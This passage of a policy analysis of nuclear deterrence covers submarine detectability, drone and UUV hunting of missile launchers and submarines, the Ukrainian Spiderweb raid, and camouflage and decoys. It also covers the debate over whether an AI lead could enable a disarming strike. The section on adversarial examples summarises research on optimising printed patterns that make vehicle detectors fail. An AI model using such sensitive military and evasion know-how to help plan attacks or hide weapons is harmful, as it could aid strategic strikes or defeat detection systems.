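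Some of the evidence is thin. One paper counted as evidence that new sensors could detect quiet submarines was about finding sharks from traces of DNA in seawater. A single 2015 report on undersea warfare supplied evidence on eight of the ten issues, so the opinions were far from independent. The definition of transparency is also too weak for a disarming strike, since it requires only that sensors be able to detect a large object in the water, while a strike would require a navy to track every missile submarine at the same time.

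Their argument about surprises is harder to answer, especially over 30 years, because Stefanick's forecast mainly covers the next 20 and estimates based on known sensors cannot rule out an unknown one. The argument is a reason for uncertainty, but it does not support a figure as high as 80 per cent.

Asia Times reports that David Stupples, a British professor of electronics, thinks the oceans could become transparent much sooner, in the mid-2030s, as radar made the skies transparent in the last century. In a separate article reprinted by Asia Times, Stupples argues that AI could make submarine hunting predictive rather than reactive, much as meteorology moved from observing the weather to forecasting it.

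Predicting where a missile submarine is likely to be could greatly shorten the search. If software narrowed the likely location to a tenth of the patrol area, the 180-day search in Stefanick's example would take 18 days. But navies have few tracks of quiet submarines to base predictions on, whereas meteorologists have long records of past weather. Crews can also vary their routes once they suspect that someone is predicting them. The comparison with radar is even weaker than the one with weather forecasting, because no signal travels through the sea as well as radio waves travel through air. Sound comes closest, and navies already use it.

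The claim that Chinese AI can find submarines with 95 per cent success comes from Chinese articles reporting that an AI system for hunting submarines could leave an enemy submarine with only a 5 per cent chance of survival. That figure comes from a computer simulation. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI, a British defence institute, note that such a system would need several connected layers of active and passive sensors, and presumably a great deal of data on how the target submarines sound. The simulation cannot show that China has done the hardest parts of the task, which are putting those sensors in the right places and recording the sounds of American missile submarines.

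### Which submarines are most exposed?

American missile submarines in the open ocean are the safest. Stefanick calls them essentially invulnerable and expects them to remain so for at least 20 years. Their missiles can fly about 12,000 kilometres, so the submarines can hide in most of the world's oceans and still reach their targets. British and French submarines are also quiet and can use the open Atlantic, so they are hard to detect for much the same physical reasons.

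Britain is even more exposed, because it keeps only one submarine at sea. In Stefanick's example, after 60 days the hunters have about a 60 per cent chance of finding any particular submarine, compared with 10 per cent for finding all five. An enemy that followed Britain's one submarine out of port would not need to search for it. For Britain, and for France when only one of its submarines is on patrol, an enemy's ability to track the submarine in the first days after departure may matter more than any sensor in the open ocean.

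Chinese submarines are probably the loudest of the five large fleets. In 2009 American naval intelligence rated China's then-current class as easier to detect than Russian attack submarines of the 1980s. Newer versions are quieter, and Horowitz (2026) told a commission of the US Congress that China is undertaking arguably the most consequential undersea expansion since the Cold War. A retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the US Navy could not count on locating even the older Chinese submarines once a crisis began.

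Russia's newest missile submarines are only slightly noisier than its newest attack submarines, which an American general described in 2021 as nearly as quiet as American ones. Russia and China would lose much more protection than the United States if their submarines had to leave their bastions, the defended waters near home, because American and allied sensors monitor the exits.

India's submarines carry short-range missiles, so they have to patrol closer to their targets. That leaves an enemy a much smaller area to search, and making the submarines quieter cannot fully offset this disadvantage.

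Any country's submarines are easy to find in port. Satellites can detect them at the pier and on the surface as they leave, and one accurate weapon could destroy several moored together. In a crisis, a navy can send more of its working submarines to sea, but this could alarm a rival, as dispersing launchers could.

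## What could drone swarms add?

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another, for instance by dividing up a search area or assigning targets among themselves. Drones that are each flown by a separate pilot are not a swarm, although a hundred of them can do a lot of damage.

Coordination matters most to an attacker who must destroy every target. Suppose 100 drones reach 100 missile launchers, each drone picks a launcher at random, and every attack succeeds. The chance that no drone picks a given launcher is 0.99 to the power of 100, so about 37 launchers would survive. It would take about 460 uncoordinated drones to bring the expected number of survivors below one, while a swarm that divided up the targets would need only 100 drones to destroy them all.

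Unlike satellites, drones can stay close to a target and strike as soon as they find it, whether or not they fly in a swarm. Israeli drones did both over Iran once they could fly there. A drone five kilometres from a launcher is 100 times closer than a satellite 500 kilometres up, so the same camera would show details 100 times smaller. The drone can also fly below the clouds. If it carries a warhead, it can keep the launcher in view until impact, so the attacker doesn't have to cover everywhere the launcher might have driven since the last sighting. Fetter and Sankaran think that autonomous vehicles could in principle find and target launchers with live updates from satellites.

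### Ukraine's raid on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 small first-person-view drones, which pilots steer by watching video from the drone's camera. The Security Service of Ukraine, which ran the operation, says it sent the drones into Russia, followed by modular wooden houses, then hid the drones under the houses' roofs and loaded the houses onto trucks. Near the bases, the roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out. According to *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by the defence intelligence company Janes, the operation took 18 months to plan and targeted five bases. The strike on one of them, Ukrainka, failed because the munitions exploded on the way.

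Accounts of the damage differ. The Ukrainian service first said that 41 aircraft had been hit, most of them beyond repair, in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'*. Its later account, *June 1, 2025*, lists all 41 as destroyed. The Moscow Times' *Russia to Repair Damaged Bombers, Deputy Foreign Minister Says* (2025) reports that the Russian minister said the aircraft were only damaged and that Russia would restore them. It also reports that American officials thought up to 20 had been hit and about ten destroyed.

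Janes compared video of the attack with before-and-after satellite images and concluded that the drones destroyed 12 aircraft, damaged two and possibly damaged eight more. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, also counts 12 destroyed: seven Tu-95 heavy bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane. This is probably the best estimate, because outsiders can check the images behind it. Satellite images can miss light damage, but even if all 22 aircraft in Janes's count were hit, that would be only about half of Ukraine's figure. Kristensen and colleagues' count of the surviving heavy bombers suggests that Russia lost about a tenth of that fleet.

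AI seems to have played a small part in the raid. Janes thinks the drones flew to the bases along pre-programmed routes and that pilots, possibly in Ukraine, then took over through the mobile phone network. The Ukrainian service says some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads went off automatically on contact. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) relays reports that Ukraine trained the AI on old Russian aircraft in museums so that the drones would hit weak spots. But it says the drones navigated with ArduPilot, free autopilot software popular with hobbyists, and following a stored route does not require machine learning. Ukraine has not published how many drones hit an aircraft without a pilot's help. None of these accounts describes the drones coordinating with one another,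 so the raid was probably not a swarm attack.

### Why dispersed launchers are harder to hit

The bombers were large, stationary and parked in the open at bases Ukraine had known about for years. Three days before the raid, a commercial satellite had photographed two of the aircraft that drones reached at Olenegorsk. Ukraine could therefore choose the targets in advance and drive the drones to them.

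An attacker would have to search for a launcher that has left its garrison. Suppose the launcher has a 30-minute head start at 40 kilometres an hour, and each small drone searches a strip one kilometre wide at 60 kilometres an hour, or one square kilometre a minute. The launcher could be anywhere in about 1,260 square kilometres when the search begins, and with fewer than 168 drones, that area would grow too fast for them ever to cover it all. With 168, the search would take about half an hour, even if the software recognised the launcher at once. For 100 launchers in separate places, the attacker would need nearly 17,000 drones already waiting nearby. The search would be narrower if the launchers kept to roads, but trees, tunnels and air defences would make it harder.

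Launchers still in garrison are more like the bombers, because the attacker knows where to send the drones. Garages give the launchers some protection, but a drone waiting outside could attack when the doors open.

Russia has since moved its bombers. Satellite images show most of the Tu-95s at a single base, Ukrainka, in the far east, and the newer Tu-160s spread among several bases. Ukrainka's distance from Ukraine gives it little protection against drones that arrive by truck, and Ukraine has already tried to hit it.

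### Following a submarine out of port

An uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) is a robotic submarine, autonomous or remotely controlled. A UUV would have the best chance of finding a missile submarine as it left port or passed through a narrow strait, and could then try to follow it out to sea.

Geography exposes some fleets to this more than others. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that only Chinese and British missile submarines have to pass through such narrow waters to threaten their main targets. They were not very worried about either fleet, because China also has mobile land-based missiles that can reach the whole United States, and watching the waters north and south of Ireland, which British submarines use, would probably take a great many sensors. The case for not worrying is weaker for Britain, which relies on submarines alone.

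The defender can also jam, deceive or destroy vehicles waiting in a strait. In the Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026), a wargame about Taiwan, long-range underwater drones showed promise for surveillance before a war and for swarming attacks in narrow passages, but they proved vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait.

After the strait, the main problem is energy. Water resistance rises with about the square of speed, and power is resistance multiplied by speed:

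power ∝ v³, and energy per kilometre = power / v ∝ v²

Doubling the speed therefore takes eight times the power and four times the energy per kilometre. A Remus 600, a small American UUV, can operate for about 70 hours, according to Marine Link. The table assumes that it can do so at 5 kilometres an hour and that a missile submarine patrols for 70 days.

| Submarine's speed | How long one UUV can follow | Distance covered | UUVs needed in relay for the whole patrol |
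|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 70 hours | 350 km | 24 |
| 10 km/h | about 9 hours | 88 km | 192 |
| 15 km/h | 2.6 hours | 39 km | 648 |
| 20 km/h | 1.1 hours | 22 km | 1,536 |

The true drop would be somewhat smaller, because sonar and computers use the same power at any speed. But each replacement also has to reach the right place in time. At 10 kilometres an hour there would be 191 handovers. If each had a 99 per cent chance of working, the chance of following the submarine for the whole patrol would be about 15 per cent.

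Larger vehicles do much better at low speed. China is testing UUVs with a claimed range of 18,500 kilometres and a claimed speed of 37 kilometres an hour. If they achieve that range at 10 kilometres an hour, one could follow a slow submarine for 77 days, but at 37 kilometres an hour it would last only about 37 hours. A nuclear submarine can keep up a high speed for as long as its crew wants, so it could outrun the vehicle, but it would make more noise, which other sensors might pick up.

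An uncrewed surface vessel has more energy than an underwater drone because its engine can take in air, and it can use radio. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed one to trail quiet diesel-electric submarines, according to War on the Rocks. But a navy escorting its missile submarine could see such a vessel and obstruct it.

### Reporting what a drone has found

A UUV that follows a submarine is useful for a strike only if it can report the submarine's position or attack by itself. Underwater links are slow and work only over short distances. Longer links need a relay on the surface or in the air, which an enemy can jam. RAND, quoted in The Strategist's *Defence White Paper FAQs*, doubts that further research will help much, because the limits come from physics and from practical constraints such as the vehicle's mast height.

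A vehicle could surface to transmit. In ten minutes at the surface, it would fall only 1.7 kilometres behind a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour, and might find it again, but it would fall five kilometres behind one moving at 30. Two vehicles could take turns, one following the submarine while the other reported, but they would have to find each other again after every report.

Landreth and Pfau, two US Navy officers, modelled an attack submarine operating several uncrewed underwater vehicles and found that the size of its crew was the limiting factor. Better AI could help by coordinating the vehicles as a swarm. If they could plan their own search and hand over targets to each other, they would need fewer operators. They would still run out of battery and have to exchange messages through water.

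Horowitz and colleagues add that a ship or aircraft carrying weapons would probably be far away when a UUV found a submarine in the open ocean. Arming the UUV would remove the delay while that ship or aircraft came within range. But the attacker would still have to hit all the missile submarines at sea almost simultaneously, before an attack on one could alert the others.

### Would the hunter or the defender gain more?

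Baker (2024) argues in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* that uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs) will eventually be able to track American missile submarines. UUVs are much cheaper than crewed submarines, and engineers can improve them faster. Baker admits that they still need better batteries, propulsion and sonar. But he points out that a submarine may not notice a UUV behind it, because a small, slow UUV is hard to hear and using active sonar to look for it would expose the submarine.

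The best reply is that, near home, the defender's own UUVs can use active sonar along the submarine's route to check whether anything is following it, so the submarine does not have to. The US Navy has studied how to protect its missile submarines with UUVs, according to Shephard Media's *US Navy eyes using UUVs to protect Columbia submarines*. Russia reportedly built a drone control centre, with anti-drone nets, at its Rybachy submarine base in 2025.

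Distance also favours the defender. At 5 kilometres an hour, the small UUV in the table could travel 50 kilometres from port, stay there for 50 hours and return to recharge. One that started 175 kilometres away would have to turn back as soon as it arrived. A foreign navy would therefore need bigger vehicles or a mother ship close to the defender's coast.

The defender also needs to break the trail only once before the submarine reaches deep water. The hunter then has to search the ocean for it again. The Hoover Institution expects that UUVs and other new technologies might transform submarine operations mainly in the late 2030s and 2040s.

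### American and Chinese programmes

China has the most ambitious UUV programme. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026) compares the country's largest vehicles with the American Orca and the Australian Ghost Shark, and describes several smaller Chinese ones.

| Vehicle | Country | Length | Speed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-extra-large UUV (two designs) | China | about 40 m | 37 km/h, claimed | 18,500 km |
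| AJX-002 | China | 17–20 m | up to about 56 km/h | about 1,850 km |
| UUV-300 | China | 11.5 m | 9 km/h | 834 km |
| Orca | United States | 26 m | 15 km/h | 12,000 km |
| Ghost Shark | Australia | 12 m | 13 km/h | 1,600 km |

China was testing the two largest designs in the South China Sea in autumn 2025, and the United States has no comparable programme. Horowitz cautions that public information is scarce and that the vehicles may perform worse in the water than their specifications suggest. They are likely to be easier to detect than small UUVs because they are more than a third as long as a Chinese nuclear attack submarine.

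China mainly wants these vehicles for mapping the seabed, laying mines, cutting cables and fighting near its own coast, but a range of 18,500 kilometres would be enough to cross the Pacific.

### Watching, hunting or preparing to attack?

A government that finds foreign drones near its nuclear forces may not be able to tell why they are there. A UUV outside a submarine base could be mapping the seabed, waiting for an attack submarine that uses the same port, or preparing to follow or sink a missile submarine. The largest Chinese UUVs can carry sensors, mines or torpedoes, and nobody can see the payload from outside. Counting the UUVs would not help identify the purpose if a navy would send the same number for each. Baker warns that such encounters could cause false alarms, and that a malfunction or a collision could make them worse.

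Drones near a single base could be there for many reasons, but drones near every missile submarine and launcher garrison at once would be much harder to explain as anything other than preparation for a disarming strike. Because a government may not find every drone, it might assume there are more than the few it has found.

Ukraine's raid targeted aircraft that had been firing conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, but the Tu-95s among them are also part of Russia's nuclear forces. Russia's 2024 doctrine allows nuclear use if an attack on important military sites would disrupt its nuclear response. It also allows nuclear use if Russia has reliable data that aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off in large numbers and crossed its border. The raid arguably could have met the first condition, but it did not clearly meet the second because the drones crossed the border as cargo.

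Russia did not respond to the raid with nuclear weapons, and the Carnegie Endowment concludes that such attacks in a local conventional war will not provoke it to do so. In *Introduction*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) also note that the new weapons in Ukraine have not so far led to nuclear escalation, though they worry that conventional weapons and AI could together threaten mobile nuclear forces. The raid is weak evidence about a war between nuclear powers, because Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow it up with. If American drones had destroyed the same bombers, Russia would have had to consider that a nuclear strike might follow.

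The owner of the drones may not want to clear up doubts about where they are and what they carry. Horowitz argues that such uncertainty about China's underwater vehicles helps China by making its rivals more cautious.

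## How can the hiding side deceive sensors and algorithms?

Uncertainty also protects the weapons that satellites and drones search for, and their owner can create it deliberately. Militaries used nets, decoys and false radio traffic to do this long before machine learning. The hiding side now has to fool software as well as people, but it can also use software to produce the fakes.

### What each countermeasure defeats

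Fetter and Sankaran list countermeasures against cameras, radar and radio interception. The table adds tunnels and shelters, and shows what could still reveal a launcher.

| Countermeasure | What it defeats | What could still expose the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnels | All sensors overhead | Known entrances, since crews have to come out to fire |
| Identical shelters | Cameras and radar, which cannot show which shelters are full | A satellite or drone overhead when the launcher moves |
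| Nets and paint | Cameras | Engine heat, radar echoes, wheel tracks |
| Decoys | Identification | Missing heat, movement or support vehicles |
| Radar-absorbing materials | Radar | Cameras, or a dark patch where the ground should be bright |
| Jamming | Radar | The jammer's own signal, which gives the attacker a reason to look there |
| Landlines, lasers, short bursts, changing frequencies | Radio interception | Cameras and radar |
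| False transmissions | Radio interception | No vehicle where the signal came from |
| Disguise as an ordinary truck | Identification | Guards, unusual routes, spies |

Shelters work by multiplying targets. If a country builds ten identical garages for each launcher and moves the launchers only when no satellite is overhead, an attacker has to destroy all ten to be sure of hitting one launcher. Large satellite constellations weaken this method because they leave fewer gaps in coverage when launchers can move unseen.

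Some newer camouflage is meant to work against several sensors at once. *ACROSS*, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a European project to develop adaptive materials that would conceal soldiers and vehicles in several parts of the spectrum.

### A missile launcher that looked like a truck

Besides building decoys that look like launchers, the hiding side can disguise real launchers as harmless objects, a technique called anti-simulation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on, but never deployed, an intercontinental missile and launcher that would have looked from the outside exactly like a common semi-truck and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that it would have been indistinguishable from the other trucks on Soviet highways even in the sharpest satellite images.

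With this method, ordinary traffic provides the decoys for free. If 100 launchers drove among 300,000 identical trucks, an attacker striking at random would hit about 3,000 trucks for every launcher. But each launcher would also have to travel like an ordinary truck. An armed convoy would give it away, and few governments would want to send a nuclear missile down a public road without one. The disguise would make every similar truck a possible target.

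### Why decoys and camouflage work better together

An attacker with two sensors can strike only the vehicles that both sensors flag, or every vehicle that either one flags. Suppose a country has 100 camouflaged launchers and 1,000 decoys. Each sensor recognises 70 per cent of the launchers and mistakes half of the decoys for launchers, and the sensors' errors are independent.

If the attacker lists only objects that both sensors classify as launchers, the list contains 49 launchers and 250 decoys. If one sensor is enough, it contains 91 launchers and 750 decoys. An attacker that struck all 841 objects on the longer list would still miss nine launchers.

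Decoys push the attacker to list an object as a target only if both sensors identify it as one, because otherwise the list becomes too long. But camouflage then needs to defeat only one of the sensors, so a country with decoys can manage with worse camouflage.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier mislabels it. A designer with a copy of a neural network can calculate which changes to an image would most reduce the network's confidence that the image contains a vehicle. The designer makes those changes and repeats the calculation, often thousands of times.

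To use this on a real vehicle, the designer has to confine the changes to a patch that a printer can reproduce. The patch also has to work in images nobody has taken yet, so the designer looks for the pattern with the lowest average score:

P* = arg min E[s(x, t, P)]

Here s is the network's confidence that scene x contains a vehicle when pattern P is on the vehicle, t is a random change in angle, size or lighting, and E is the average over many scenes and changes.

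An adversarial pattern is much weaker when it has to work on many vehicles instead of in one known image. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured this in simulation with a network that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. A pattern designed for a single known image made the network miss 47 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. A pattern designed for all the vehicles made it miss 6.5 per cent, or 3 per cent when limited to printable colours. A missile crew would need the more general pattern, because it cannot know what image the satellite will take.

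### Tests with printed patterns

Early outdoor tests gave opposite results. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested printed patterns on or around three cars filmed from above, and the detector's confidence fell by 25 to 85 per cent. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested patches by filming a Jeep in the Californian desert, mostly from about 120 metres up, and found them "entirely ineffective". Du and colleagues had designed their patterns using images of the test sites, whereas Hartnett and colleagues had not and also faced glare, dust and a greater distance.

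The more recent tests are not much more encouraging for the hiding side:

- Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, put a patterned foam board 1.2 metres wide on car roofs. In digital tests it hid 57.5 to 74.6 per cent of the vehicles that the software had detected without it. Outdoors it worked only when the drone was between about 10 and 100 metres away.
- Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, wrapped an entire Peugeot in a printed pattern and photographed it from the ground and from a rooftop about two storeys up. They measured some effect, but much of it had been lost between the computer and the car.
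- Shrestha and colleagues put printed patterns on two model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match a drone's height. None of the 21 trials within the intended range fooled the detector.

The last result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if the true success rate were 13.3 per cent, higher than the 12.1 per cent seen in simulation, 21 failures in a row would happen one time in 20. Shrestha and colleagues also warn against applying the result to full-size vehicles outdoors.

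Long and colleagues also label success rates of 71.5 and 75.6 per cent as real-world results. These figures are hard to rely on because they describe their physical tests as qualitative and give the same two numbers among their digital results.

Digital tests can even favour the method that works less well outdoors. Woo and Lee (2026) report in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* that patterns on the ground around a car cut the detector's score by 86 per cent in digital tests, compared with 73 per cent for a pattern on the roof. The roof pattern worked better in the 2021 outdoor tests that they use for comparison. They suggest this is because the roof pattern stays aligned with the car, while small errors in placing the ground patterns spoil the effect.

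Satellites would be harder to fool than drones in one respect, because their images are coarser. The patterns in the simulation were two metres wide and each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, so a pattern was about 36 pixels across. A pattern would have to be 18 metres wide to span as many pixels in a satellite image with half-metre resolution, which is nearly the length of a large launcher and several times its width. A crew with room for an 18-metre sheet could use an ordinary camouflage net instead, which would also work against human analysts.

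### Fooling several sensors at once

A pattern that fools a camera may have no effect on an infrared image. Long and colleagues tried to fool both by using the fact that dark colours absorb more sunlight and become warmer. Against one detector, their full method succeeded 69.2 per cent of the time in visible images and 73.8 per cent in infrared. Without the step that predicts how colours will look in infrared, the rates fell to 41.3 and 20.7 per cent.

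If the two sensors failed independently, the full method would fool both about 51 per cent of the time, and the simpler one less than 9 per cent. The tests were digital, so the rates would probably be lower outdoors.

Patterns that rely on sunlight also change with the weather. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, use materials that give off different amounts of heat at the same temperature. The heat that a surface radiates follows

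j = εσT⁴

where T is the temperature, σ is a constant and ε is the material's emissivity. Polished aluminium has an emissivity of about 0.15 and industrial ceramic about 0.90, so the ceramic radiates six times as much heat whenever the two are equally warm. The pattern therefore keeps its contrast as the air warms or cools. Huang and colleagues fooled detectors that combined visible and infrared images, but only in simulation.

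Radar is the largest gap in this research. According to *SAIPAS* (2025), researchers had simulated adversarial attacks on software that recognises targets in synthetic aperture radar images, but nobody had physically demonstrated one. Most of the simulations used corner reflectors, metal plates set at right angles that bounce radar straight back to its source. Since radar is the main way to search at night or through cloud, a country could not yet count on adversarial patterns to hide its launchers. Older methods, such as using reflectors to imitate a large vehicle, do not require knowing the enemy's software.

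### Geist's case for deception

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argued in a 2023 book that AI may help deception more than detection. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises the idea as AI acting as a "fog of war machine" that would preserve nuclear deterrence by keeping an attacker uncertain. Karadeniz (2025), reviewing the book in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, explains that such a machine would combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception in a single system. Geist also thinks total awareness is unattainable in principle, because of the limits of reasoning under uncertainty.

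Probability theory shows why collecting more data may not help:

odds after a signal = odds before × P(signal | real launcher) / P(signal | decoy)

Fetter and Sankaran think generative AI could make false transmissions very hard to distinguish from real ones, and they say that deploying hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one would be fairly simple and cheap. Suppose there are 200 decoys for every real transmitter, so the odds that a given transmitter is real are 1 to 200. If the attacker detects a signal that a real launcher is ten times as likely as a decoy to send, the odds rise to 1 to 20. But if the false traffic has exactly the same statistical properties as the real traffic, the odds stay at 1 to 200 however long the attacker listens.

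Geist's argument works best for radio traffic, documents and online images, which software can produce in bulk. It is less convincing for satellite images, because the hiding side still has to put something on the ground that looks like a launcher unless it has broken into the satellite's computers.

### How an attacker could expose the decoys

A decoy would have to fool every sensor. If it has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of four independent checks, for example on its shape, heat, radar echo and radio traffic, it has only a 41 per cent chance of passing all four.

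Decoys are even more vulnerable to long observation. A decoy with a 99 per cent chance of not being recognized as fake on any given day has less than a 3 per cent chance of going unrecognized for a year. Its chance over two weeks is 87 per cent, which is a good reason to keep decoys in storage until a crisis.

Leaks are probably a bigger danger to decoys than better image recognition. Someone on the hiding side has to know which launchers are real in order to give firing orders, so a spy or a hacked maintenance database could expose every decoy at once. Kallenborn's point about spies and Bracken's about hacked phones matter most here. But the hiding side could plant a false list, which the attacker would have to check with the same sensors the decoys were built to fool.

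### Why peacetime tests cannot settle the question

If a country keeps its best countermeasures out of peacetime exercises, an attacker first encounters them during a war. Fetter and Sankaran doubt that the attacker could adapt in the run-up to a nuclear war.

Even if the hiding side used no new tricks, testing would be difficult. A disarming strike on 100 launchers needs a system with a 99.9 per cent success rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system reaches that rate, an attacker would have to run about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. It would also have to know where the launchers were in each trial, because its sensors would not record the launchers they missed.

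The attacker could test its sensors and algorithms on its own vehicles, but the trials would cover only the tricks its engineers had thought of. The US Air Force's target-recognition program failed when the sensor and angle changed, even though nobody was trying to deceive it.

The hiding side has a similar problem, because it does not have a copy of the attacker's software. In Long and colleagues' digital tests, a pattern designed against one detector succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time against that detector, but only about 48 to 57 per cent of the time against three others. An intelligence service's software might differ from the original detector much more than those three did.

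Keeping a deception secret also limits its value as a deterrent. A trick the attacker doesn't know about may save the launchers once an attack begins, but it does nothing to discourage the attack. A government may therefore want its rival to know that it has good decoys, but not what they look like.

### What each side would pay

Fetter and Sankaran calculate that taking radar images of an area 75 per cent of the time would require 88 large satellites at one-metre resolution, or 300 at ten centimetres. At about $1 billion each, they would cost $88 billion or $300 billion. At an assumed $10,000 each, 200 decoy transmitters for each of China's 132 mobile intercontinental missiles (26,400 in all) would cost $264 million, about a quarter of the price of one large satellite.

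Physical decoys would cost more, but they could also use up warheads. If each of the 132 launchers had nine convincing decoys and all of them were parked, an attacker would need at least 1,320 warheads instead of 132. If the attacker could identify 90 per cent of the decoys without mistaking any real launchers for decoys, it would need only about 251. The decoys' value therefore depends much more on how convincing they are than on what they cost to build.

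The comparison somewhat overstates the attacker's costs, because the attacker would also use the satellites for many other things. Fetter and Sankaran note that ordinary military needs are driving the new constellations, so the extra cost of using them to hunt nuclear launchers could be small. A large lead in AI could lower the attacker's costs further. Still, MacDonald's finding that several countermeasures are cheap or already available suggests that hiding is usually more cost-effective than hunting, at least for a country with enough territory and a competent army.

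### Building more weapons instead

A government that cannot test its deception against the enemy's real software may prefer more missiles. Fetter and Sankaran think a capable country should be able to counter persistent surveillance with camouflage, concealment and deception, but they are unsure whether governments will consider that enough without also building more nuclear weapons.

China is the main example of such growth. SIPRI's estimate of its arsenal rose from 350 warheads in 2021 to 620 in 2026, and China built its three new silo fields over roughly the same period. An attacker who aimed two warheads at each of the 320 silos would need 640. If only somewhat more than 100 of the silos contain missiles, as the Pentagon believes, the attacker would use about six warheads for each missile destroyed. The empty silos work as decoys because cameras cannot distinguish them from loaded ones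 once the lids are closed.

The new silos could greatly increase the number of warheads needed for an American first strike. Even if the United States used only seven warheads against each mobile intercontinental missile, attacking those missiles and all the silos would take nearly its whole deployed long-range force. Without the new silos, the attack would take about 970 warheads, or 58 per cent of that force.

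It is much less clear how far fear of American sensors caused the build-up. Analysts usually treat better surveillance as one part of a broader Chinese worry that accurate American weapons could destroy most of China's force and missile defences could stop the rest. They also cite motives unrelated to survival, such as wanting great-power status or more leverage in a crisis. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger arsenal could make China's leaders less anxious, but even if it does, that would not show why the arsenal grew.

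China's decision to build hundreds of silos in open desert may or may not reflect a fear that satellites would find its mobile launchers. If that were its only fear, more tunnels and decoys would seem a more natural response. But a government that had lost confidence in hiding its missiles might well choose weapons that do not depend on being hidden, especially if it was also acquiring the satellites it needed to launch them on warning.

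## Could a large lead in AI make a disarming strike possible?

Silos and decoys can offset gradual improvements in an adversary's technology, but they might not if a large lead in AI let the adversary design and build sensors, interceptors and missiles much faster than the defender could respond. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that this could happen by the mid-2030s. A longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, adds that only the United States or China could plausibly attempt it.

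### Pimpale's argument

Pimpale lists six things an attacker must do at once: delay or disable launch on warning, destroy the missile submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, shoot down any missiles that survive, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. In Pimpale's view, none of these is physically impossible, and the obstacle has been the cost of doing them all on the necessary scale.

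Missile defence shows how AI could change that. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. But if one state automated its engineering and cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, while its rival still paid $1 million per missile, the rival would be the one spending ten times as much. Pimpale expects similar savings on radar satellites and underwater drones.

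The attack that Pimpale considers most feasible would come without warning in peacetime. Russia and China would have their mobile launchers in garrison and most of their submarines in port, so the attacker would have to search only for the few submarines at sea. Missiles fired on low trajectories from the attacker's submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in about ten minutes, while Lieber and Press estimated in 2006 that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and respond. Missile defence would then have to stop only the missiles that survived the strike.

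Pimpale argues that more accurate warheads could get around the nuclear taboo by killing fewer people. A warhead that lands within 10 to 15 metres of a silo could destroy it with an explosion of only 0.3 kilotons, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands. But such a small warhead would be nearly useless against a moving launcher. Blast radius scales with the cube root of energy, so a 0.3-kiloton warhead covers about a fiftieth of the area that a 100-kiloton one does. A low-casualty strike would therefore have to hit mobile launchers while they were still parked.

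### How much could automation save?

Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware roughly tenfold. The evidence includes an index of industries' exposure to AI, which places aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile, about level with real estate. This ranking suggests AI could do much of the work, but the index does not measure how much money that would save.

The accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, are more informative. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and overheads such as finance and legal work another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on producing and launching what they sell. If AI eliminated the first two categories, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. For a tenfold reduction, the cost of production and launch would also have to fall by 68 to 80 per cent.

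Some of that is possible, because production costs include engineers' salaries and expensive components. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost a few thousand. Pimpale attributes the difference mainly to the cost of research and testing, which makers must recover from few sales. But mass production would spread those costs over more units even without AI. A $10 billion development programme adds $227 million to the price of each interceptor if 44 are built, but only $100,000 if 100,000 are built. AI might therefore save more on designing many kinds of weapon than on making many copies of one.

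Pimpale's figures differ most from official ones on interceptors in orbit, which would hit missiles while their engines were still burning. Pimpale estimates that a superpower with advanced AI could deploy 100,000 of them for about $20 billion, or $200,000 each including launch. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a national missile defence like the one the Trump administration wants would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that, under this estimate, each orbiting interceptor would cost $22 million and 7,800 of them could engage only ten missiles at once. At that price, Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors would cost $2.2 trillion.

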